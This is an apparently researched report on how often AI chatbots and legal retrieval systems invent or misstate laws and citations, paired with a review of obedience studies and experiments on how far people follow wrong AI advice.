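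*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) shows how much the share of answers containing a faulty claim can differ from the share of claims that are faulty. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) systems search documents before answering. On questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a system that paired keyword search with GPT-5 and one that paired a different search method with GPT-4 each made an unsupported or false claim in 20.1 percent of answers. Yet only 1.5 percent of the GPT-5 system's claims were faulty, compared with 3.0 percent of the GPT-4 system's. The GPT-5 system's answers were much longer, averaging 17.9 claims compared with 6.9, so each answer had more chances to contain a faulty one.

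The measured rate of fake citations also depends on where researchers collect them. The rates that Zhao and colleagues found in scientific papers were all below 2 percent of references, but writers and moderators had already had a chance to remove fakes. The rate in a model's raw output could be much higher.

### What the legal tests found

Dahl and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test, asking public chatbots about US federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives the hallucination rates as 58 percent for GPT-4 and 88 percent for Llama 2. Both models are long out of date, and the figures are not rates of invented authorities. In one task, the researchers supplied the citation and year of a real case and asked for its main holding, so a wrong answer misdescribed a real decision. Liu and colleagues point out that the labels for this task depended on whether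 two model outputs agreed, not on a check against the decision. They checked 300 of the entries by hand and confirmed only 42 as free of hallucination, so the poor results do not seem to be due to the weak labels.

Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools, which retrieve documents before answering. Vendors had marketed some of these as free of hallucinations. The researchers preregistered their evaluation, committing to a method before they saw any results. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the tools still hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, compared with at least 58 percent for general-purpose models. Retrieval probably accounts for some of the improvement, though the comparison also mixes different systems. These rates are per query, so an answer with one error counts the same as an answer with six. Many of the errors may have been misdescriptions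 of real cases, so the share of queries that produced an invented authority may have been far lower than 17 percent.

Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring how often models invent authorities. They gave 92 drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had at some point been the default for free users. The tasks called for documents like those that had got people into trouble in court. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, all of which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it matched no real case or if the case at that citation had a different name. They did not count misquotations or misdescribed holdings.

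Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25 percent of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The estimated probability of so large a difference between the two later models arising by chance is about 0.001. The risk of finding an invented case somewhere in a whole brief is much higher than these rates. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would contain at least one invented case about 12 percent of the time at the GPT-4o rate and about half the time at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also include more citations per document and choose less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, which makes checking slower.

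The test gives reason to doubt that each release will invent less than the last, but one reversal in one company's models doesn't establish that newer models in general invent more. The test included no model newer than GPT-5.1, so it gives no rate for the much stronger models available in December 2026. It also covers only American case citations, so the 6.57 percent is not an estimate of how often a chatbot invents statutes, circulars or refund policies.

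Das and colleagues published their results in August 2026, but the systems they tested also used older models. They compared eight systems on 317 expert-validated questions and answers about the GDPR and a French-language civil code. Between 8.3 and 48.3 percent of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or failed to support. They also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. For several systems this rate is higher than the ordinary one, which their definitions should make impossible, so it is safer not to rely on it.

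The researchers found that questions written from the standpoint of a citizen or a civil officer generally led to more hallucinations than questions written as a legal expert would put them. Hallucination rates were also high for questions with a false premise, which a good answer has to reject. The main benchmark had only 13 of these, too few to be strong evidence, but the rates were high again in a separate set of 142 questions that legal experts had drafted by hand. A tenant who asks how to comply with the seven-day rule is asking as a citizen and, without knowing it, relying on a false premise.

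### AA-Omniscience and the newest models

The most current figures for the models people were using in late 2026 come from a general test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. *AA-Omniscience* explains that the company used an AI agent to draw up the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. Law is one of six subject areas, along with health, business, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the October 2026 revision, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Scores on the revised test are therefore not comparable with older ones.

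Artificial Analysis calculates its "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of incorrect answers by the number of all responses that were not correct (errors, partial answers and refusals). The rate corresponds to the bottom row of the table above. In late October, the company put it at 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

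Astra's 59 percent hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, not among all questions. The same November article ranks it second of all models for accuracy on this test. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, also combines high accuracy with a high hallucination rate. It answered 79 percent of questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it must have answered about 12 percent of questions wrongly. That is a little over half of the 21 percent it did not get right, which is its hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a rate of 8 percent because it seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but that low rate does not make it a good choice for legal advice.

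The net score penalises guessing only mildly. A wrong answer cancels one right answer, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than half sure. That threshold may suit trivia, but it is much too low for an eviction deadline. Artificial Analysis sets a heavier penalty in its version of a legal work test by Harvey, the legal AI company, where even a document that meets every criterion earns nothing if it contains a material hallucination. This discourages an agent from adding a doubtful citation to a good draft, but not to a draft that would earn nothing anyway.

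None of the AA-Omniscience percentages measures how often models invent authorities. Most of the questions have nothing to do with law, and a wrong date counts as much as a made-up statute. The rate also leaves out every question the model got right, so it isn't the chance that a given answer is false. A low rate is mildly reassuring that a model will admit ignorance, but measuring how often it cites laws that don't exist would require asking it about laws and checking the ones it cites.

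### Chatbots on voting rules

Voting rules are closer to the tenant's problem because they are official requirements with deadlines. McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), describes a test of seven chatbots that the Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. In October, 13.9 percent of answers about the logistics of voting were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the research used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active.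 The nonprofit replied that it had compared that interface with the website and found similar answers.

A larger test with a fuller account of its method gives similar totals. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June, with web search on, by asking them 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten US states in English and Spanish. The researchers wrote complete answers from official sources beforehand, and human analysts then coded the responses with help from an AI model. In English, 6 percent of responses were outdated and another 6 percent were inaccurate in other ways. The combined rate was 12 percent in English and 18 percent in Spanish. The researchers asked each question only once. They chose states partly because their rules had recently changed, so the national rate is probably lower.

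Their coding scheme also shows why a test of voting answers cannot give a rate of invented authorities. An outdated answer describes a rule that was once real. The "inaccurate" category includes invented requirements, deadlines and documents, but also answers that present a conditional outcome as automatic or simply contradict the official source. Inventions therefore make up an unknown part of the 6 percent. The test that NPR reported even combines wrong and outdated answers in a single figure.

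Many voting answers never name a law. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) put 77 prompts about voting with a disability to five chatbots and found, among other errors, a false claim that election officials must provide curbside voting. CDT's description of this error mentions no false citation, only the false duty. Before counting, an assessor has to decide whether to include duties with no named source as invented authorities. A count limited to named laws would miss this error, although a disabled voter could rely on it and arrive at a polling place where nobody was required to bring a ballot to the car.

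## What research on obedience predicts

An invented rule does most of its harm when somebody acts on it. Since the early 1960s, psychologists have studied when people obey authority, and in several of their best-known experiments the authority was fake. These experiments give an assessor some idea of what makes people comply and what makes them stop. None of them involved a language model or a made-up statute, so applying their results to the tenant and section 903 requires inference.

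### Milgram's experiment

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment with 40 men from around New Haven who believed they had volunteered for a study of memory at Yale University. Each man met a second volunteer, who was actually an accountant trained for the part. A rigged draw made the participant the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner", who was strapped into a chair in the next room. The teacher tested the learner on word pairs and, after every wrong answer, had to press a switch that seemed to give him an electric shock. There were 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, and the teacher had to move up one switch each time.

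At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. Whenever a teacher balked, the experimenter went through four prompts in a fixed order. He first said "Please continue", then "The experiment requires that you continue", then that it was "absolutely essential" to go on, and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

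All 40 men went as far as 300 volts, and 26 went to 450. The other 14 stopped between 300 and 375. Fourteen psychology students who had read a description of the set-up expected, on average, that about 1 person in 100 would reach 450. The experimenter could not punish the men for refusing and had told them that the $4.50 fee was theirs for turning up. Many of those who went on did so without thinking it was right, and they trembled, sweated or protested that the experiment was senseless.

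Milgram staged much of the authority in his experiment. The experimenter was a high school biology teacher in a grey technician's coat, and the shock generator was a prop with a professionally engraved panel and a maker's name. The university, Yale, was real, but the men had no way to check anything else, and Milgram reports that none of them suspected the machine. In this respect they were more like the tenant than textbook accounts of "obedience to authority" suggest.

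According to The Psychologist, a British psychology magazine, Milgram used trial and error in pilot work to find what he called "the strongest obedience situation". The 65 percent of participants who reached 450 volts is therefore not a natural rate of human obedience. His later variations are more useful to an assessor than that figure, because they show what happened when he weakened the situation.

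### Taking away the authority cues

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the counts against his handwritten summary sheets and combined the 21 versions in which full obedience meant going to 450 volts. Across these, 323 of 740 participants (43.6 percent) obeyed fully. The versions below are the most relevant to authority.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
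|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room at Yale, learner audible next door | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Experimenter called away, leaving a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Experimenter called away, leaving recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Learner mentions heart trouble, at Yale | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Same heart-trouble script at Yale, different actors | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Same heart-trouble script in a dingy office in Bridgeport | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
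| Ordinary man whom the experimenter put in charge of the shock levels | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Ordinary man who only suggested the shock levels | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Participant free to choose the shock levels | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell sharply when the experimenter left the room. Milgram later wrote that after the experimenter left, some participants gave weaker shocks than the instructions required and did not tell him. An experimenter in the room would have seen this, so part of the obedience in the standard version probably depended on his watching.

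Milgram's experiments give only weak support to the common belief that an impressive institution makes people obey. When he moved the experiment to a shabby office in Bridgeport to remove the prestige of Yale, seven fewer people out of 40 went to the end than in the matching Yale version. If the setting made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that wide a little more than one time in ten. Changing the two actors while staying at Yale lowered the count by almost as much. Haslam and colleagues analysed all 21 versions together and found no reliable effect of the setting. A modest effect is still possible, because Milgram tested only 40 people in one office outside Yale.

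In one obedience experiment, an actor posing as an ordinary volunteer proposed raising the shocks, and only 4 of 20 participants followed him. He did so on his own initiative, and the experimenter had left the shock levels to the participant's discretion, so the proposal was a suggestion rather than an order. When the experimenter expressly gave another such actor the job of setting the levels, 11 of 20 participants went to 450 volts. Textbooks often cite the first result as proof that orders fail without a legitimate authority behind them, but Haslam and colleagues think the lack of a clear direction explains it better than the actor's lack of rank. Both groups were small, but the comparison suggests that someone with no authority of his own can borrow enough from somebody else to be obeyed. A chatbot that tells a tenant what the Housing Act requires borrows authority from a legislature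 in much the same way.

Explicit direction had the strongest effect in the combined analysis. When nobody told participants to raise the shocks, 12 percent reached the top, against 49 percent in the other versions. Open opposition also had a large effect. When two fellow teachers (both actors) refused to go on, only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. Most participants also stopped early when two experimenters contradicted each other, though sources differ on the count. Scientific American reports that nobody went to 450 volts, while Haslam and colleagues count 4 of 20, using the second part of a two-part session because the first part stopped at 150 volts.

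These experiments took place more than sixty years ago. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) repeated the procedure with 70 adults but stopped at 150 volts, the point where the learner first protests aloud, because ethics rules would no longer have let him go further. According to The Psychologist, 70 percent were willing to go past that point, compared with 82.5 percent in the 1960s. Burger used Milgram's data to estimate how many would have continued to the end. In that data, 79 percent of those who passed 150 volts did so, which gives about 55 percent of Burger's participants (0.70 × 0.79). The estimate assumes that people who continue past the first protest behave now as they did then, and nobody has been able to check that directly.

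### Nurses and a doctor they had never met

Milgram's participants were in an unfamiliar situation and had few rules of their own to apply, whereas nurses have many. In a field experiment published in 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested whether nurses would follow a doctor's order that broke several of those rules. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a caller who introduced himself as Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on duty, one at a time, and asked each to check the cabinet for a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, but the caller told the nurse to give a patient 20. He said he was in a desperate hurry and promised to sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

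Dr Smith ordered the nurses by telephone to give a drug called Astroten. None of them had met him, the hospital did not allow telephone orders for medication, and Astroten was not on the ward's approved list. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, a harmless placebo, before a hidden observer stopped them. Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. When the researchers described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at a different hospital, 31 said they would refuse.

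In Hofling's interviews afterwards, about half of the nurses who had complied said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Only this second group deferred to the doctor on the dose. The first group had failed to check it, perhaps because the order seemed routine. Nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and got annoyed when anyone refused. Similarly, people could accept an invented law because they trust the source even though the law looks odd, or because they never look closely enough to notice anything odd. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" might help those who notice something odd more than those who don't.

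In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the telephone call with 18 nurses, but the caller used the name of a real doctor they knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could talk to colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give the overdose. Because the researchers changed three things at once, we can't be certain which made the difference. The familiar name is the least likely explanation, because a doctor the nurses knew should have carried more authority than an unknown Dr Smith. Knowing the drug and being able to ask someone about it are more likely explanations. The difference between 21 of 22 nurses in the earlier study and 2 of 18 in this one is far too large to be chance, though the studies were eleven years apart and involved different groups of nurses.

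Later medical simulations give less extreme results. In *Errors During Resuscitation*, Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017) had an actor playing a senior physician join 48 simulated emergencies and order a heart drug to be given at the wrong dose and in the wrong way. Half of the teams followed the order. Teams did so more often when the actor behaved more hierarchically and when they challenged him poorly, and the rate differed between hospitals. So having colleagues present is not enough to prevent obedience if none of them speaks up effectively. Training may not be enough either. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, the students had practised speaking up for patient safety about two weeks before the experiment. Simply Psychology reports that 21 of the 59 still did not directly challenge a senior doctor who kept failing to insert a breathing tube.

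Ordinary hospital practice seems to lie between these results. Nurses interviewed for *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* usually double-checked doctors' orders, often in pairs, but sometimes skipped this on busy wards. People who know they should verify an instruction may still not do it when short of time.

### A guard's uniform

Hofling's nurses worked in a hierarchy where refusing a doctor could make their lives difficult. Bickman (1974), in *The Social Power of a Uniform*, tested pedestrians, who had no obligation to obey the experimenter. Dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard, he told passers-by to pick up a paper bag, give a dime to a stranger or move away from a bus stop. Overall, 38 percent complied with the guard, 19 percent with the civilian and 14 percent with the milkman, according to Put This On's *The Roots And Perception Of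 Police Uniforms* (2020).

The milkman's low figure suggests that people respond to uniforms associated with giving orders rather than to uniforms in general. Brad Bushman later found a similar pattern when a woman told people to hand over money. According to the NZ Herald, almost three-quarters complied when she wore a dark blue, military-looking uniform, compared with about half when she dressed either scruffily or formally, so looking important did not help her. A guard has no more right than a milkman to make someone give away a dime, so people apparently recognised a type of authority without considering whether the request fell within its powers. A tenant who sees an official-looking section number could make the same mistake, even if the section is real but governs something else.

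Bickman's second experiment tested whether people obeyed the guard because he was watching. Simply Psychology reports that they complied with him more than with the civilian whether or not he could see them, and that Bickman considered legitimacy the most likely source of the guard's power. This matters for chatbots, which aren't present to watch people comply. The result seems to conflict with Milgram's finding that obedience dropped once the experimenter left, but the difference may come from the tasks. Giving away a dime is quick and easy, while Milgram's participants had to keep giving a man what they believed were painful shocks, and had a strong reason to stop once nobody was watching. If so, people will obey an absent authority most often when it asks for something easy. The tenant, for example, might readily send off a form because of an invented rule but resist leaving her home.

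### Why people obeyed

Researchers still disagree about why people complied, and their explanations lead to different predictions about an invented rule. Milgram believed people have a deep tendency to obey those they see as legitimate authorities. He later added that an obedient person enters an "agentic state", in which he sees himself as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feels responsible for the result. This account fits the need for explicit direction and the fact that men continued while denouncing what they were doing. But their distress counts against the claim that they no longer felt responsible, since they would then have had little reason to tremble.

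Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that participants continued because they identified with the experiment's scientific purpose. (Alexander Haslam is a different psychologist from Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*.) Their best evidence is how participants responded to the experimenter's four prompts. Participants tended to continue when he told them that the experiment required it. They typically refused when he gave the fourth prompt, the plainest order, which told them they had no other choice. If people simply submitted to orders, that prompt should have worked best.

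The order of the prompts weakens this evidence. The experimenter used them in sequence, so only people who had already resisted three of them heard the fourth. These were the most stubborn participants, and a polite request might have failed with them too. In a 2014 experiment, Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this problem by giving each participant just one kind of prompt during an unpleasant online task, choosing negative words to describe various groups. Participants persisted more when their prompt appealed to science and less when it resembled an order, though the task was much milder than giving shocks.

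Other support for the theory is weaker. Haslam and Reicher say that greater identification with the experimenter strongly predicts how many people went to 450 volts in each version. But Haslam and colleagues explain that the identification scores came from psychologists and students who estimated how a participant would probably have felt. Haslam and Reicher also cite the drop in obedience in commercial premises, which the combined analysis did not confirm. When participants in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* explained why they had obeyed orders to shock another person, 31 of 70 mentioned the needs of science. Others said that following an order was normal, or that the shocks were too mild to matter. These explanations may be rationalisations, but they suggest that obedience has no single motive.

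For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding and littering, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Those who thought legal authorities were entitled to obedience reported breaking the law less often. This belief depended on whether they thought the police and courts treated people fairly, and it predicted compliance better than their estimates of the chance of being caught.

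Tyler's work comes closest to the tenant's situation because it concerns whether people obey the law when nobody is supervising them. It suggests that an invented law could be effective without any threat, and that people who respect the law could be the easiest to mislead. The evidence is limited because respondents reported their own behaviour, the study was not an experiment, and the laws were real and familiar. Someone who obeys the speed limit out of respect for the law may be more sceptical of an unfamiliar section that would take away her home, particularly if it doesn't allow her a hearing.

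Gina Perry, one of the researchers behind *Meta-Milgram*, has raised a more basic doubt about Milgram's results. If participants suspected that the shocks were fake, their behaviour shows little about how far people will go in hurting someone. In Milgram's own follow-up questionnaire, only 56 percent said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks, though a further 24 percent thought he probably was. In 2020, Perry and colleagues published an analysis by one of Milgram's assistants that Milgram had never reported. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed in the shocks gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. Milgram's obedience figures therefore probably overstate how many people would knowingly harm someone on command. Some participants may have claimed doubts afterwards to excuse themselves, but that is unlikely to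 explain the whole pattern.

A participant who thought the shocks were fake could obey without hurting anyone, so doubt made obeying easier for him, but if the tenant doubts that section 903 exists, she has a reason to stay in her home. Perry's evidence lowers the estimate of how much cruelty an authority can get people to commit, but it is much less informative about how readily people accept that an authority is genuine.

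These explanations are partly compatible, and none accounts for everything. The evidence is strongest against the idea that a commanding tone produces obedience. People seem to respond better to a clear requirement that appears to come from an institution or purpose they accept. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists further explanations, including people's reluctance to defy someone openly, their surprise at the situation and their tendency to continue what they have started. All three depend on a live encounter or a series of steps, which a single chatbot answer does not provide.

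### Impostors

Criminals who pose as officials offer the closest human parallel to an invented authority. Over about a decade, one or more callers claiming to be police officers persuaded managers at dozens of American restaurants and shops to detain and strip-search employees. In the best-documented case, a man calling himself Officer Scott phoned a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in April 2004. He told an assistant manager that an 18-year-old employee had stolen a purse and that he had the store's manager on another line. Over more than three hours, he had the assistant manager search the young woman, then had another man guard her and induced him to sexually assault her.

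The hoax ended when a maintenance worker refused to take part. The assistant manager then phoned her own manager, whose authority the caller had invoked. The manager had been asleep and had not spoken to any police officer. That one call exposed the hoax, and the assistant manager could have made it at any point, just as the tenant could look up section 903 before she packs.

The case shows how much a false authority can get people to do without a uniform, badge or document. Getting them to comply took sustained effort from the caller, who stayed on the line, answered objections and escalated his demands gradually, as Milgram's experimenter did. The case does not show how often people obey such calls, because managers who hung up had less reason to report them.

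Fraud figures have the same gap. Consumers reported losing $789 million to government impostors in 2024, up from $618 million in 2023, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. These figures leave out unreported losses and the far larger number of approaches that presumably failed. They also don't separate victims who believed they had a legal duty to pay from those who panicked at the thought of arrest. They do show that invented official demands work often enough to be profitable, even with no official present and many public warnings against them.

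### What carries over to a chatbot's answer

The obedience experiments are more useful for predicting which conditions will raise or lower compliance than for predicting how many people will comply. Experiments with AI advice can then test the predictions about conditions. In Milgram's experiment, 65 percent of the men pressed the last switch on the shock generator, but this does not mean that 65 percent of a housing charity's clients will obey an invented section of a law.

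Milgram's results suggest that the tenant will be less likely to comply because nobody is supervising her in person, especially if the demand is costly. Bickman's suggest that she may still comply because she thinks the rule is legitimate. If she fears the bailiffs, it won't matter to her that the chatbot cannot see whether she has packed.

The tenant can also pause, whereas Milgram noted that his participants had little time to reflect and no chance to discuss the situation with anyone. She can put her phone down, ring an advice line or read the act. The nurses who could consult colleagues mostly refused. But she may not use the opportunity to check. An invented deadline leaves less time for checking, much as Dr Smith's hurry did, and people often turn to a chatbot when they have nobody else to ask.

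Of the prompts in Milgram's obedience experiments, "The experiment requires that you continue" most resembles an AI answer that reports a rule to a tenant. Both attribute the demand to something other than the speaker, and that prompt worked better than a direct order. "Under section 903, you must leave within seven days" combines an impersonal source with an explicit instruction. An answer saying that notice periods vary and that she might consider moving would resemble the versions of the experiment in which participants chose the shock levels themselves, and hardly any of them went to the end. An assessor should therefore treat a specific duty with a named source as riskier than a vague warning, even if both are false and the vague one sounds more alarming.

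The reader's prior knowledge probably matters too. Astroten was new to Hofling's nurses, whereas Rank and Jacobson's knew what too much Valium does. Similarly, a housing lawyer would recognise that a seven-day eviction deadline is too short, but the whole act would be unfamiliar to the tenant, so the same output can be nearly harmless to the lawyer and dangerous to the tenant.

In all these laboratory and hospital studies the harm fell on somebody else, whereas the tenant would be giving up her own home. Self-interest may make her resist more than Milgram's participants did, or fear may make her give in sooner. We can't tell which from these experiments. They are more like the case of an official who applies an invented rule to another person, such as a benefits clerk who rejects a claim because a chatbot cited a circular that does not exist. In one version of Milgram's experiment, participants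 only read out the word pairs while someone else pressed the switches, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. In another version, participants had to hold the learner's hand against a metal plate, and 12 of 40 stayed to the end. A clerk who rejects a claim on a screen is in a position much more like that of the participants who read out the words.

An assessor who feels sure that no sensible person would follow a rule as strange as section 903 may be wrong. The psychology students felt much the same about 450 volts, as did 31 of 33 nurses about Dr Smith's order. Simply Psychology also describes a 2025 study by Mazzocco and colleagues in which 414 adults predicted far less obedience than Milgram had found, and less for themselves than for other people. Telling half of them the real result did not significantly change what they predicted for themselves. The people who made these predictions were not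 the ones who faced the order, so the size of the error is uncertain. But the predictions were consistently too low, so an assessor should not rate an invented rule as harmless just because she would have ignored it.

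## Testing how far people follow AI answers that cite an authority

If people defer to a cited law, they should comply more often with an AI answer that cites one than with the same answer without it. No published experiment appears to have tested this with an invented law or policy. Researchers have tested only parts of the question. Some added citations to chatbot answers and asked people how much they trusted the answers. Others gave people wrong AI advice and recorded whether they followed it.

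### Citations and self-rated trust

The closest test of an authority cue is *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025). In March 2024, 303 people from an online panel each typed ten questions of their choice into a website. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the site cut them to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as numbers in square brackets. Hovering over a number revealed a web address. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

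ChatGPT had not used any of the cited pages. The researchers ran a Google search on each finished answer and attached the top results, which they called valid citations. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 got random ones instead, drawn from other participants' questions.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both groups that saw citations gave significantly higher ratings than the group that saw none, but five citations did no better than one. The rise of about 0.4 points is small because individual ratings typically varied by more than two points around the average.

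After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, Ding and colleagues found that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones. Answers with random citations therefore scored only about 0.13 points above answers with none. They conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. They also treated all 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

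Participants checked a citation in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8 percent. This figure is generous because the researchers counted a mouse hover as a check, whether or not the participant opened the page. Some hovers may have been accidental, which could partly explain why 59 of the 101 people with five citations checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 people with one.

People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues see this as support for the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. On this reading, people checked because they already had doubts, but an unconvincing web address could also have created the doubt. Checking a random citation did not noticeably reduce people's trust in the chatbot's later answers, so one bad citation apparently didn't make them warier.

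A trust rating does not measure what a person would do next. A tenant could rate the answer about section 903 at 8 and still ring an advice line, or rate it at 5 and start packing because she is afraid to take the risk. Participants in this experiment had nothing at stake, and because they chose their own questions, they may already have known many of the answers. The researchers also did not measure whether people trusted true answers more than false ones.

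Trust and reliance may even move in opposite directions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI for practical tasks and reports that showing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because it makes checking easier. Explanations without sources can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a tool that extracts data from documents. People who got an AI-written explanation were less likely to notice the tool's errors than people who got the source text or passages from it.

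An invented law's section number may therefore raise trust as a citation does, but there is no source text to expose the error. The tenant would have to find the Housing Act herself and notice that it stops at section 80, which takes far more effort than moving a mouse to check a citation.

### Following answers that are wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured what people did with wrong answers from an AI. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments used seven reasoning-test questions, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

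Participants could consult a chatbot on each question or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and consulted it on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

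People who consulted the chatbot submitted its wrong answer four times in five, but this overstates how many it misled, since many would have given that tempting answer anyway. A separate group of 121 people without a chatbot got 45.8 percent of the questions right, while people with a chatbot set to be wrong got 31.5 percent right. That drop of 14.3 points covers every question, including those on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot affected only the 52.8 percent of cases in which people consulted it, the drop in those cases was about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). Wrong advice therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly a quarter of those cases.

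Having the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. They rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for the group without it, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They got fewer questions right, but they followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people without a time limit did (72.3 percent with the limit, 74.6 percent without). This is weak evidence against the idea that people are more likely to believe what they're told when they're rushed.

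In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers they consulted, more than double the 20.0 percent in the control group, but they still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

| Questions answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
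|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People who received pay and feedback tried harder and did better on every kind of question, including the one they answered without the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, the paid group scored about 19 points lower than when working alone, and the unpaid group about 12 points lower. The third experiment's figures for working alone come from a single question per person, so they are too weak to show that pay and feedback made the harm worse, but pay and feedback did not clearly reduce it either.

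Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which of the two helped. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback separately. Participants discussed five difficult questions with a chatbot that argued for one of two possible answers to each. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to tell the chatbots apart, trusting a reliably correct one 67 percent of the time and a reliably wrong one 21 percent. Without feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the correct one 38 percent, a difference that was not significant.

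In a pilot, students got only 47 percent of these questions right, about what they would get by guessing, so participants had little knowledge to help them resist a bad argument. A tenant who has never read the Housing Act is in much the same position, and she is also unlikely to get the feedback that protected people in this experiment.

### Reversing a decision to fire

Reasoning puzzles have low stakes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tried to make a decision feel grave by presenting it as a drone strike, after reminding participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to choose from memory which it was. A robot gave its opinion, the participant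 chose again, then fired a missile or withdrew. Each person did this 12 times.

The robot's opinions were random. Participants almost never changed their minds when it agreed with them, but when it disagreed, they reversed their decision about whether to fire in 61.9 percent of cases in the first experiment (135 people in a laboratory) and 66.7 percent in the second (423 people online). In the laboratory, their first identifications were right 72.1 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than chance.

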